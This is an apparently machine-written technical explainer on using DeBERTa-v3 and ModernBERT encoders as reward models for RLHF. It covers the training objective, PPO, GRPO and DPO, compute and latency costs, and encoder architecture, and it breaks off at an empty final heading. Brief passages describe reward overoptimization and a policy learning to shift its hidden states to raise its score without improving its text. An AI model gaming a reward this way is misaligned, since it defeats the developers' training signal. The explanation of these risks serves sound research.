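# DeBERTa-style encoders as reward models for RLHF, and what model size adds to preference accuracy and policy training

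## What a reward model does and how an encoder differs from a generative model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, usually with a single number, so that training can favour the answers people prefer. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers build most reward models from generative language models with billions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Encoders, a smaller kind of network, can do the same job with 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters. Developers who choose an encoder usually use Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3 or the more recent ModernBERT.

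RLHF exists because some goals are hard to write down as a rule. Developers who train models on mathematics often compute the reward with a program, since a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. No program can check whether a reply to a frightened person is kind enough, but people can compare two replies, so RLHF starts from their comparisons.

### One prompt, from human choice to trained policy

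Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates style with the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking" and two replies. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and choosing one or two points to get across. Suppose a language model wrote both and a human labeler picked the warmer one. The dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, usually without the reason for the choice.

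A reward model trains on many thousands of these records with the Bradley-Terry loss, which converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first. After training, it might score the warm reply 1.8 and the blunt one 0.3 (invented figures, on a scale with no natural zero). People train reward models because a reinforcement-learning run produces far more text than people could grade, and the trained model can score replies that no labeler has read.

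The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. After enough rounds, the policy answers people frightened of presenting more warmly, even though no one wrote a rule about warmth.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this recipe at OpenAI with a model named InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers per prompt for 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reinforcement-learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the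 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. They chose the smaller size to save compute and because they found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Using a reward model much smaller than its policy is therefore not new, but DeBERTa-style encoders are a good deal smaller still, which saves more compute.

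### The objective

The reinforcement-learning stage tries to solve one optimization problem. In the form that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give it, with slightly different letters, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the set of training prompts $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward model $r_\phi$ has separate parameters $\phi$, which normally stay fixed while the policy trains. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the answers the policy samples, so the first term is the average score of the policy's answers.

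The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved by averaging $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the warm reply, which scores 1.8, has become ten times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta=0.05$ the penalty on that reply is 0.12, which is small compared with the score, while with $\beta=0.5$ it is 1.15, which cancels most of the score.

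The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too far reaches overoptimization, where the score still rises while true quality falls. Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of $\beta$ matters for the result. (Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term, which rewards the policy for keeping ordinary pretraining text probable. The standard statement leaves it out.)

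### How the training methods use the score

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, samples an answer from the policy and compares its reward with the prediction of a separate value model. If the reward is higher than predicted, PPO makes the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

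Direct preference optimization (DPO) in its original, offline form uses no reward model, because it trains the policy directly on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers. In the online or iterative version, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model picks a winner and a loser among them, and DPO trains on the new pair. Best-of-n does not change the policy. It samples n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

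Best-of-n and iterative DPO need only the order of the answers, whereas PPO and GRPO also use the distances between their scores. A reward model that orders answers well but spaces their scores badly could therefore work better for best-of-n and iterative DPO than for PPO and GRPO.

### What each token attends to

Encoders and decoders are both transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, gives each token a vector of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer through attention, which combines information from different tokens. In an encoder, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it, while in a decoder, the design used for nearly all generative language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

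The difference between an encoder and a decoder comes from their pretraining tasks. Take the sentence "The speaker dropped her notes". Next-word pretraining gives a decoder "The speaker" and trains it to predict "dropped". The decoder can't attend to later words because they include the answer. Masked-word pretraining hides "dropped" and trains an encoder to recover it from "The speaker" and "her notes". A decoder can write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, but an encoder's pretraining task gives it no similar way to generate text.

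DeBERTa-v3 is trained to detect replaced tokens instead of predicting masked ones. According to *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark of Slovak language understanding, a small generator network swaps some tokens for plausible substitutes, and the main network learns to label each token as original or replaced. If the generator changes "dropped" to "lost", the correct label is "replaced", even though the sentence still reads well. This task provides a training signal at every token, whereas masking provides one only at the hidden tokens.

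### Where the score comes from

To turn either network into a reward model, a developer adds a *head*, a linear layer that multiplies one token's vector by learned weights and adds up the products. The head is much smaller than the backbone (the pretrained network under it), and fine-tuning normally adjusts both. The developer must also choose which token's vector the head takes.

In a decoder the choice is forced. Only the last token has attended to the whole prompt and the whole answer, so the head goes there. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the usual formula,

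$$r(x,y)=W\cdot h_{\mathrm{last}},$$

where $h_{\mathrm{last}}$ is the final-layer vector of the marker that ends the text and $W$ holds the head's weights. In an encoder every position has attended to everything, so any of them would do in principle. By convention the head takes the first token, a special marker that stands before the text and has no meaning of its own, or else a pooled vector such as the average over all tokens. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) fits ModernBERT-large, with 395 million parameters, in this way: a linear layer on the first token's vector produces five numbers, one per grade of sentiment. A head with one output in place of five gives a reward model's architecture.

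In an encoder, the vectors of the prompt's tokens depend on the answer, so those for a phrase like "in two paragraphs" can already reflect whether the answer has two paragraphs. In a decoder, the prompt's vectors are the same whatever answer follows, but the last token still attends to both the prompt and the answer. Only experiments can show which design scores answers more accurately at a given size.

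### Scalar classifiers, joint-pair scorers and generative reward models

The most common reward model is a scalar classifier, which the literature often calls "discriminative". It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number, such as 1.8. Although it trains on pairs of answers, it is a pointwise scorer, meaning it scores each answer alone.

A joint-pair scorer takes the prompt and both answers as a single input and returns a comparison, such as a 0.82 probability that the first answer is better. Words in one answer can attend to words in the other, which should help when the answers differ in a detail. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that such models can hardly rate a single answer and need extra techniques to handle more than two. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 passes through the model, while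 a pointwise scorer needs eight.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2", an example from the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Many of these models write a critique before the verdict. The text can also include scores. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues trained, grades each answer from 1 to 10. Sampling can produce a different critique each time, so they could run the model repeatedly and add up the grades. Running a scalar classifier repeatedly adds no information because it returns the same number every time.

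In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) show that a policy trained with DPO also works as an implicit reward model, with no scoring head or written verdict. Its score for an answer depends on how much more probable DPO training has made that answer. Calculating the score requires the probability of the complete answer, token by token, which a decoder provides but an encoder does not.

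"Classifier" and "generative" describe a reward model's output, while "encoder" and "decoder" describe its backbone. People confuse the two distinctions, perhaps because a generative reward model has to be a decoder, but a decoder can also be a classifier.

| Reward model | Example output | With an encoder | With a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar classifier | 1.8 | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large reward model | Starling-RM-7B |
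| Joint-pair scorer | 0.82 for the first answer | PairRM | DeepSeek-PairRM-27B |
| Generative reward model | "Response 1 is better than Response 2" | none | DeepSeek-GRM-27B |

Most classifier reward models are built on decoders. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) even defines the discriminative type as a linear head on a decoder-only model, which would exclude encoders. But encoder classifiers exist, such as the OpenAssistant model of about 435 million parameters, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists beside the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both are scalar classifiers that differ in backbone, size and training data, so comparing them doesn't show whether generative judging beats classification.

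### Preference accuracy and the quality of the policy

*Preference accuracy* is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher. For a scalar classifier and $N$ test pairs, with $y^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the other,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^{+})>r(x_i,y_i^{-})\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it fails. Random guessing gets 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labelers whose choices had supplied their training data and 69.6% on labelers whose choices had not. Those figures look modest until one learns that the training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The measure takes no account of distance: a pair counts as correct whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 5.

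Measuring the quality of the resulting policy is a separate task and takes more work. Somebody has to run the training to the end and then have people, a stronger judge model or a set of benchmarks grade what the policy writes. Other things equal, a better reward model should produce a better policy, but only experiments can show how much better. *RRC* (2026) compares a classifier and a generative reward model trained from the same backbone, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same preference dataset. The generative model ranked answers much more accurately, but using its scores to train a policy brought only marginal gains.

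Ivison and colleagues found a wider gap between two 13-billion-parameter classifiers. Extra training data raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference accuracy, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with the higher-scoring reward model averaged 61.6 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the lower-scoring one.

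## When an encoder is worth using instead of a large generative model

Ivison and colleagues' result suggests that a developer can sometimes give up preference accuracy without harming the policy. How much compute a smaller reward model saves depends on what else the developer has to run. Scoring takes nearly all the compute in data filtering, but in a reinforcement-learning run it takes far less than writing the answers and updating the policy, unless the reward model is very large.

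### Operations in a GRPO run

A common rule of thumb is that a transformer with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token in a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

When GRPO trains a policy with 8 billion parameters, generating each token of an answer takes 16 billion operations (16 GFLOP). Computing the token's probability under the reference policy, which the KL penalty requires, takes another 16 GFLOP, and the update takes 48, for a total of 80 GFLOP per token before any scoring.

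A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters adds 16 GFLOP per token, or 17% of the new total, and one with 70 billion adds 140 GFLOP, or 64%. DeBERTa-v3-large adds about 0.6 GFLOP, which is under 1%. That estimate counts only the 304 million parameters used in multiplications. Microsoft's model card, *deberta v3 large*, puts another 131 million in the embedding layer, a table from which the network looks up one row per token without multiplying anything. Using the full count of 434 million, given in Keras' *DebertaV3Backbone model*, would raise the estimate to 0.9 GFLOP.

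Replacing an 8B reward model with the encoder therefore cuts the run's operations by 16%, and replacing a 70B one cuts them by 63%. These figures vary somewhat with the algorithm. In PPO, a value model as large as the policy adds about 64 GFLOP, which lowers the 8B reward model's share to 10%. A GRPO run without a KL penalty needs no reference pass, so the share rises to 20%.

### Uses in which scoring recurs

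Pan (2025) points out in *Tiny Reward Models* that RLHF requires the compute for a large reward model only once, whereas routing, data filtering and supervision during inference require it repeatedly.

Best-of-n has no policy update or reference pass, so its compute goes to generating and scoring candidates. An 8B policy uses 16 GFLOP per token to generate each candidate, and an 8B reward model uses another 16 to score it, so scoring takes half the compute for any n. With DeBERTa-v3-large as the reward model, scoring takes only 4% of the compute, and the total falls by roughly half. Alternatively, the developer could use the compute that best-of-16 needs with the 8B reward model to generate and score 30 candidates with the encoder.

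| Scalar reward model | GFLOP per answer token | Share of GRPO run | Share of best-of-16 | Weights at 2 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.6 | 0.8% | 4% | 0.9 GB |
| 0.6B decoder | 1.2 | 1.5% | 7% | 1.2 GB |
| 1.7B decoder | 3.4 | 4% | 18% | 3.4 GB |
| 8B decoder | 16 | 17% | 50% | 16 GB |
| 70B decoder | 140 | 64% | 90% | 140 GB |

These figures hold for pointwise scorers. A joint-pair scorer reads two answers per comparison, and comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons. An encoder the size of DeBERTa-v3-large would then need about 146 GFLOP per token of answer length, compared with 256 for an 8B pointwise scorer, so most of the saving is lost. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons and about 18 GFLOP, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer early.

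The compute comparison for best-of-n also applies to routing. Suppose an 8B model answers every request, a reward model scores each answer, and requests with low-scoring answers go to a larger model. An 8B reward model doubles the compute for each first attempt, while the encoder adds 4%.

An encoder saves the most compute in data filtering, where the answers already exist and only need scoring. Scoring a million answers of 500 tokens each would take a 70B reward model about four days, an 8B one 11 hours and DeBERTa-v3-large 25 minutes. These times assume one GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second, which is a round figure.

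A developer may also retrain the reward model repeatedly so that it keeps up with a changing policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) treats full retraining during reinforcement learning as impractical, so it freezes the backbone and updates only the head. Training all of DeBERTa-v3-large takes 1.8 GFLOP per token, compared with 48 for an 8B model, so full retraining is realistic with an encoder.

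However, a server can compute a decoder's prompt vectors once and reuse them for all 16 candidates, whereas an encoder must process the prompt again for each one. With a 2,000-token prompt and 200-token answers, this reuse shrinks the encoder's advantage over an 8B reward model from 26-fold to about fourfold. Reuse also helps decoders when a search procedure scores unfinished answers. If it scores a 500-token answer after every 50 tokens, the encoder processes 2,750 answer tokens in total, while the decoder processes 500.

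### Memory and elapsed time

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70B reward model fill 140 GB, more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold. An 8B model takes 16 GB. DeBERTa-v3-large takes 0.9 GB, including the embedding table, which uses memory even though it requires no arithmetic. In a run that already holds a policy, its optimizer state and a reference policy, the 15 GB difference between the 8B model and DeBERTa can be used to generate more answers at once.

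Elapsed time is harder to predict, because writing an answer is much slower than reading one of the same length. A decoder has to fetch all its weights from memory for each token it writes. On a GPU that moves 3 terabytes a second, fetching 16 GB takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Answers generated in parallel share each fetch, so 16 answers of 500 tokens take about 2.7 seconds. An 8B reward model reads each answer in a single pass and scores all 16 in about 0.6 seconds, while DeBERTa-v3-large needs about 0.02. The 8B reward model therefore accounts for half of the operations in best-of-16 but only about a fifth of the time. On a busy server that batches hundreds of answers, fetching weights matters less, and the reward model's share of the time rises back towards half.

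Xiao and colleagues (2023) timed RLHF training on the DeepSpeed-Chat framework and found that generation took over 85% of each step and the policy update about 10%. Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, cite that measurement and infer that scoring probably takes a very small part of the step time, though neither team timed it separately within a training step. If these shares hold in other setups, even a reward model that scored instantly could shorten a step by only about 5%.

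Pulipaka and colleagues timed OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large reward model on a laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 3060, using 32-bit arithmetic. Their prompts and answers averaged 221 tokens in total. The median time per answer on the GPU was 19 milliseconds with PyTorch's compiler and 57 without it. On the laptop's CPU, it was 336 milliseconds with ONNX Runtime, a program for running exported networks, and 602 with ordinary PyTorch. So the GPU can score 16 such answers in about a third of a second. The CPU takes over five seconds, which is acceptable for overnight filtering but too slow for a chat service.

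How the developer batches the answers matters as much as the choice of software. When Pulipaka and colleagues grouped answers of similar length into batches of eight, the GPU scored 54 answers a second with ONNX Runtime. When they padded every answer to a fixed length, it scored 10. Giving each of two simultaneous requests its own copy of the model cut throughput to about a nineteenth of what one shared copy achieved. The compiled version recompiles for each new input shape, so an answer of unusual length could cause a long pause. Their test did not cover this case.

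### The cost of a written verdict

An 8B generative judge needs 8 trillion operations to process a 500-token answer and 16 trillion to generate a 1,000-token critique. The total is three times what a scalar reward model of the same size needs. In the GRPO run above, judging would make up 38% of all operations. That share rises to 77% if the judge samples eight critiques and adds up their grades, as DeepSeek-GRM can, even if it processes the answer only once. DeBERTa-v3-large needs 0.3 trillion operations to score the same answer.

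The operation count understates the judge's running time, because the judge generates its critique one token at a time, as slowly as the policy generates its answers. On the same hardware, a critique twice as long as the answer takes roughly twice as long to generate. A developer can run the judge on separate GPUs while the policy works on other prompts, but then has to pay for those GPUs.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the time saved by using a smaller judge to train a 4B policy with GRPO on science questions, each with a list of six or more criteria. One run used an 8B judge that wrote a bare verdict on each criterion. The other used a frozen 1.7B decoder with a small trained head that returned a probability. The 8B judge took 24.98 hours of computing, 10.7 times the small judge's 2.33. But the whole run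 shortened by only 21%, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because the judging calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before. Judges that reason before each verdict would take longer, so replacing them should save more. In this experiment, the policy trained with the small judge also scored higher on the criteria, at 0.643 against 0.594.

### What an encoder gives up

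Microsoft built DeBERTa-v3 for inputs of about 512 tokens, and a chat history or a single long answer can exceed that. If the developer cuts the text to fit, the encoder may score an answer without its conclusion. ModernBERT reads up to 8,192 tokens but may be less accurate. In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026), ModernBERT-type models processed text considerably faster but scored consistently below a smaller DeBERTa. That comparison covers one language and no preference data, so it is weak evidence of how the two would compare as reward models.

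Small networks also store fewer facts. When two replies differ only in the dose of a medicine, an encoder may well prefer the one that reads better. Supplying a correct answer for comparison removes much of this handicap. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained an encoder to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, and the encoder matched the best of the generative judges tested, which ranged up to 32 billion parameters. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8B policy to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Part of the reward came from a 0.6B model that measured each explanation's similarity to a tutor's. In comparisons by three judge models, this policy was rated 1554, ahead of 1481 for a policy trained with a generative judge's scores. They call the small model, Qwen3-0.6B, encoder-only, although it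 comes from a family of decoders, and they claim it is orders of magnitude faster but give no timings. Neither experiment tested preference scoring, which usually has no reference answer.

An encoder's coverage of languages and code depends on its pretraining text. For DeBERTa-v3-large, Keras lists English Wikipedia, a collection of books and a set of English web pages. The multilingual version comes only in the base size, with 278 million parameters. Pan lists OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model at 38.5% on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, which is worse than guessing, though a ModernBERT trained for such pairs did far better. The standard DeBERTa may therefore not be able to judge a policy that writes code or text in other languages.

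An encoder gives a score without an explanation. If a blunt reply to a panicking speaker gets 0.3, the developer has to alter the reply and score it again to find out which words mattered. A large generative model can write a critique, which people can check for errors even though it may not describe how the model reached its judgment.

The encoder and the policy use different tokenizers, so the training program has to convert each answer back to text and tokenize it again. This adds little time. Pulipaka and colleagues measured about a quarter of a millisecond for this step in Python, compared with 19 milliseconds for scoring. The mismatch is more of a nuisance when a developer wants a separate reward for each token, because the two tokenizers split the text in different places.

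### Small decoders and heads on hidden states

An encoder has much less of an advantage over a decoder of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters than over the reward models of 8 billion or more compared so far. A decoder this small adds between 1.5% and 5% to the operations of the GRPO run, so using an encoder instead saves at most a few per cent. Small decoders also often accept longer inputs, and one from the policy's own family can share its tokenizer. In a training run, the choice between the two should therefore depend on how accurately they score. The proportional saving is larger in filtering because no text is generated, and DeBERTa-v3-large does less than a fifth of the arithmetic of a 1.7B decoder.

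Small decoders can be cheap to train, too. Xie and colleagues trained the head of their frozen 1.7B judge on 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. More generally, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a small network can learn preference probabilities accurately from fixed embeddings (the vectors a frozen model produces for a prompt and answer), given enough data. The proof assumes that the true reward is a function of the embedding, so if the frozen model has not encoded the quality people care about, no head can recover it.

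The cheapest arrangement puts the head on the policy itself. The vectors the policy computes while writing an answer, called hidden states, carry information about whether the answer is right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a reward model called SWIFT that reads them. For each token $t$, SWIFT joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector and computes from it a score $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The reward for the answer is the weighted average

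$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the long vector has 33 × 4,096 entries, so two outputs require about 270,000 weights. That is roughly a thousandth of the number of non-embedding parameters in DeBERTa-v3-large.

On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.2% of the problems in a single attempt. Best-of-16 with SWIFT raised this to 59.4%, while the best of six published reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters reached 52.4%. SWIFT had an advantage because those six had never been trained on Llama's answers, but a 7B reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data as SWIFT reached only 53.0%. The labels in these experiments recorded whether answers were right or wrong, so the results don't show whether a head this small could pick the kinder of two replies.

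*Features as Rewards* (2026) reports a similar advantage over generative judging. When used to choose among 256 samples, small heads on a model's hidden states beat a prompted Gemma judge by nearly 15 percentage points. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning cost about $3,818, so a method built on small heads can still be expensive.

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the policy's hidden states, and the policy could learn to shift them in a way that raises the score without improving the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write tasks, avoids this by passing each finished task through a frozen reference model and placing the head there, so the reward depends only on the text. A GRPO run with a KL penalty already passes every answer through a frozen reference policy, so a head on that policy would add almost no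 computation.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SWIFT needs a separate head for each policy and access to the policy's hidden states, or at least its scores for possible next tokens. Many commercial models expose neither the states nor the scores. An encoder needs only text, so a developer can train it once and use it to score answers from any model, including models available only through an API.

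## Choosing a pretrained encoder

A reward model's knowledge of language comes mostly from its encoder's pretraining. If the pretraining text contained no code, a few tens of thousands of preference pairs are unlikely to make up for it, so much of the reward model's ability depends on the choice of encoder. For English, the choice is mostly between DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT. They differ in how they handle word order, in their pretraining task and in their pretraining text, and most published comparisons change all three at once.

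### Disentangled attention

"Take the tablets, not the syrup" and "take the syrup, not the tablets" contain the same words, so an encoder has to use each word's position as well as its content. BERT, the 2018 Google model from which most later encoders descend, adds a position vector to each word's vector before the first layer, so attention works on the combined vector. *DeBERTa* (He et al., 2020) keeps content and position in separate vectors, a design called disentangled attention.

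Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, which controls how much information flows from token $j$ into token $i$. In DeBERTa the score is the sum of three products:

$$A_{i,j}=\underbrace{Q^c_i\cdot K^c_j}_{\text{content-to-content}}+\underbrace{Q^c_i\cdot K^r_{\delta(i,j)}}_{\text{content-to-position}}+\underbrace{K^c_j\cdot Q^r_{\delta(j,i)}}_{\text{position-to-content}}$$

The query $Q^c_i$ comes from the content of token $i$, and the key $K^c_j$ comes from the content of token $j$. The matrices $K^r$ and $Q^r$ contain keys and queries for relative positions such as "one place to the right", and $\delta(i,j)$ selects the entry for the position of $j$ relative to $i$.

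He et al. illustrate this with the words "deep" and "learning", which depend on each other much more when they are adjacent than when they are in different sentences. If "deep" is token $i$ and "learning" is token $i+1$, the content-to-content term compares the two words regardless of their positions. The content-to-position term compares "deep" with the vector for "one place to the right", and is high if adjectives usually depend on the word that follows them. The position-to-content term compares "learning" with the vector for "one place to the left".

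Suppose that when "learning" is adjacent, the content term is 28 and the two position terms are 14 and 7, a total of 49. The network divides this total by $\sqrt{3d}$, which is 13.9 if each vector has $d=64$ numbers, giving a score of 3.5. If "learning" came 40 tokens later, the content term in the first layer would still be 28, but the position terms might be −7 each, reducing the total to 14 and the score to 1.0. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so "learning" gets about twelve times as much weight when it is adjacent. The design omits a fourth product, position-to-position, because it would be the same for any two words at a given distance and so adds little.

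The original DeBERTa distinguishes relative positions only up to 512 tokens. Beyond that, all tokens on the same side share one position vector. The model can still process longer inputs, but a word 600 tokens away gets the same position vector as one 900 tokens away in the same direction.

DeBERTa-large averaged 90.0 on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks. RoBERTa-large, an improved BERT with the same depth and width as DeBERTa-large, averaged 88.8. DeBERTa trained on about half as many samples as RoBERTa, drawn from 78 GB of text compared with RoBERTa's 160 GB.

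### Replaced-token detection

DeBERTa-v3 keeps this attention and changes the pretraining task to replaced-token detection, which Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *ELECTRA*. In this task the main network has to label the tokens that a small generator has replaced. The generator guesses about 15% of the tokens from their context, and a guess that happens to match the right word counts as original. Both networks train together on the loss

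$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda L_{\text{RTD}},$$

where $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the generator's loss on the hidden words, $L_{\text{RTD}}$ is the main network's loss on its labels, and $\lambda$ is 50. The developer discards the generator afterwards and fine-tunes only the main network.

In a 500-token text, masked-word pretraining gives the network about 75 predictions to learn from, while replaced-token detection gives it 500. The advantage is smaller than that ratio suggests, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than the identity of a word, but it is still large. With the same training compute, Clark and colleagues' base-size model scored 85.1 on GLUE, compared with 82.2 for BERT. Replaced-token detection also removes a mismatch in BERT, which trains on texts containing mask markers that never appear in fine-tuning.

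The generator has to be weak enough to make mistakes. Clark and colleagues got the best results with a generator a quarter to half the size of the main network, and they suspect that a stronger one makes the task too hard. Learning to spot plausible but wrong words may help a model judge answers, but the comparisons below don't isolate that effect on preference pairs.

### Gradient-disentangled embedding sharing

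ELECTRA's two networks share a single embedding table. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) found that their training tasks pull this table in opposite directions. For example, the generator's task moves the vectors for "dropped" and "lost" together because the words fit many of the same gaps, while the main network's task moves them apart because that network has to detect when one has replaced the other.

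Giving each network its own table stops the conflict, but the main network then loses what the generator learns about word meaning. DeBERTa-v3 uses a compromise:

$$E_D=\mathrm{sg}(E_G)+E_\Delta.$$

$E_G$ is the generator's table and $E_D$ is the main network's. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes on the values of $E_G$ but blocks updates to it, so the main network can adjust its own table only through the correction $E_\Delta$, which starts at zero. After training, the developer adds $E_G$ and $E_\Delta$ and saves the sum as a single table, so a reward model built on the encoder needs no extra memory or computation.

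He, Gao and Chen tested the changes on base-size models trained on Wikipedia and books. They measured accuracy on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. DeBERTa scored 86.3 with masked-word pretraining. Replaced-token detection raised that to 88.8 with a shared table, 88.3 with separate tables and 89.3 with the compromise, so it accounts for most of the improvement. ELECTRA, which combines replaced-token detection with ordinary attention, scored 85.8 in the same comparison, which suggests that disentangled attention contributes about as much. That estimate is rough because the ELECTRA figure may come from a run with other settings.

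The improvement was largest on tasks with little training data. From DeBERTa-large to DeBERTa-v3-large, accuracy rose from 88.3 to 92.7 on a task with 2,500 examples and from 92.3 to 93.0 on a task with 364,000. The v3 model was also pretrained on twice as much text, so the method can't account for all of the improvement, but a developer with only a few thousand preference pairs still has some reason to start with v3.

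### ModernBERT

In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) built ModernBERT from parts that had already worked well in generative models. The model returns to masked-word pretraining, with 30% of the tokens hidden.

For word order ModernBERT uses rotary positions. The network treats each query and key as a list of two-number arrows and turns every arrow through an angle proportional to its token's position. The product of an arrow $q$ at position $i$ and an arrow $k$ at position $j$ is then

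$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega+\varphi\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the rotation per position and $\varphi$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. The absolute positions cancel and only the distance $i-j$ remains. Some arrows turn fast and distinguish neighbours, while others turn slowly and distinguish distant tokens. DeBERTa gets its position information from two additional products per pair, whereas rotation needs none, so fast attention programs written for generative models also work for ModernBERT.

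Every third layer uses global attention, in which each token attends to the whole input. In the other layers, each token attends only to tokens within a 128-token window. On an input of 8,192 tokens, a local layer makes 64 times fewer comparisons than a global one, but the saving is small for a 200-token reply. In a long conversation, it is mainly the global layers that connect an instruction at the start with an answer at the end.

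Warner and colleagues first trained ModernBERT on 1.7 trillion tokens, using inputs of 1,024 tokens. They then slowed the rotations of the rotary position embeddings in the global attention layers and trained on another 300 billion tokens, with inputs of up to 8,192. The text is mostly English and includes web pages, code and scientific papers. DeBERTa-v3's training data was 160 GB of text, or about 40 billion tokens at four bytes each. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 8,192 sequences, or about 2 trillion tokens if every sequence had 512. So the two models processed similar amounts of text, but DeBERTa-v3 went through a much smaller collection about 50 times.

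On GLUE, ModernBERT-base scored 88.4 and DeBERTa-v3-base 88.1, but at the large size DeBERTa-v3 was ahead, with 91.4 against 90.4. ModernBERT was far ahead in code search, where the large models scored 59.5 and 21.2 at matching code with its description. DeBERTa-v3 had little or no code in its pretraining, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the same was true of RoBERTa-large, which scored 47.3. DeBERTa-v3 did badly at every search task in which the model encoded the query and the document as separate vectors, including those with ordinary text.

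A reward model usually processes the prompt and the answer together. This is closer to re-ranking than to search, because a re-ranking encoder also takes two texts, a query and a document, as one input and returns a relevance score. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026), a comparison of training methods for re-ranking, describes DeBERTa-v3 as very effective at that task. DeBERTa-v3's poor search results are therefore a weak reason to reject it as a reward model.

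### Speed and parameter counts

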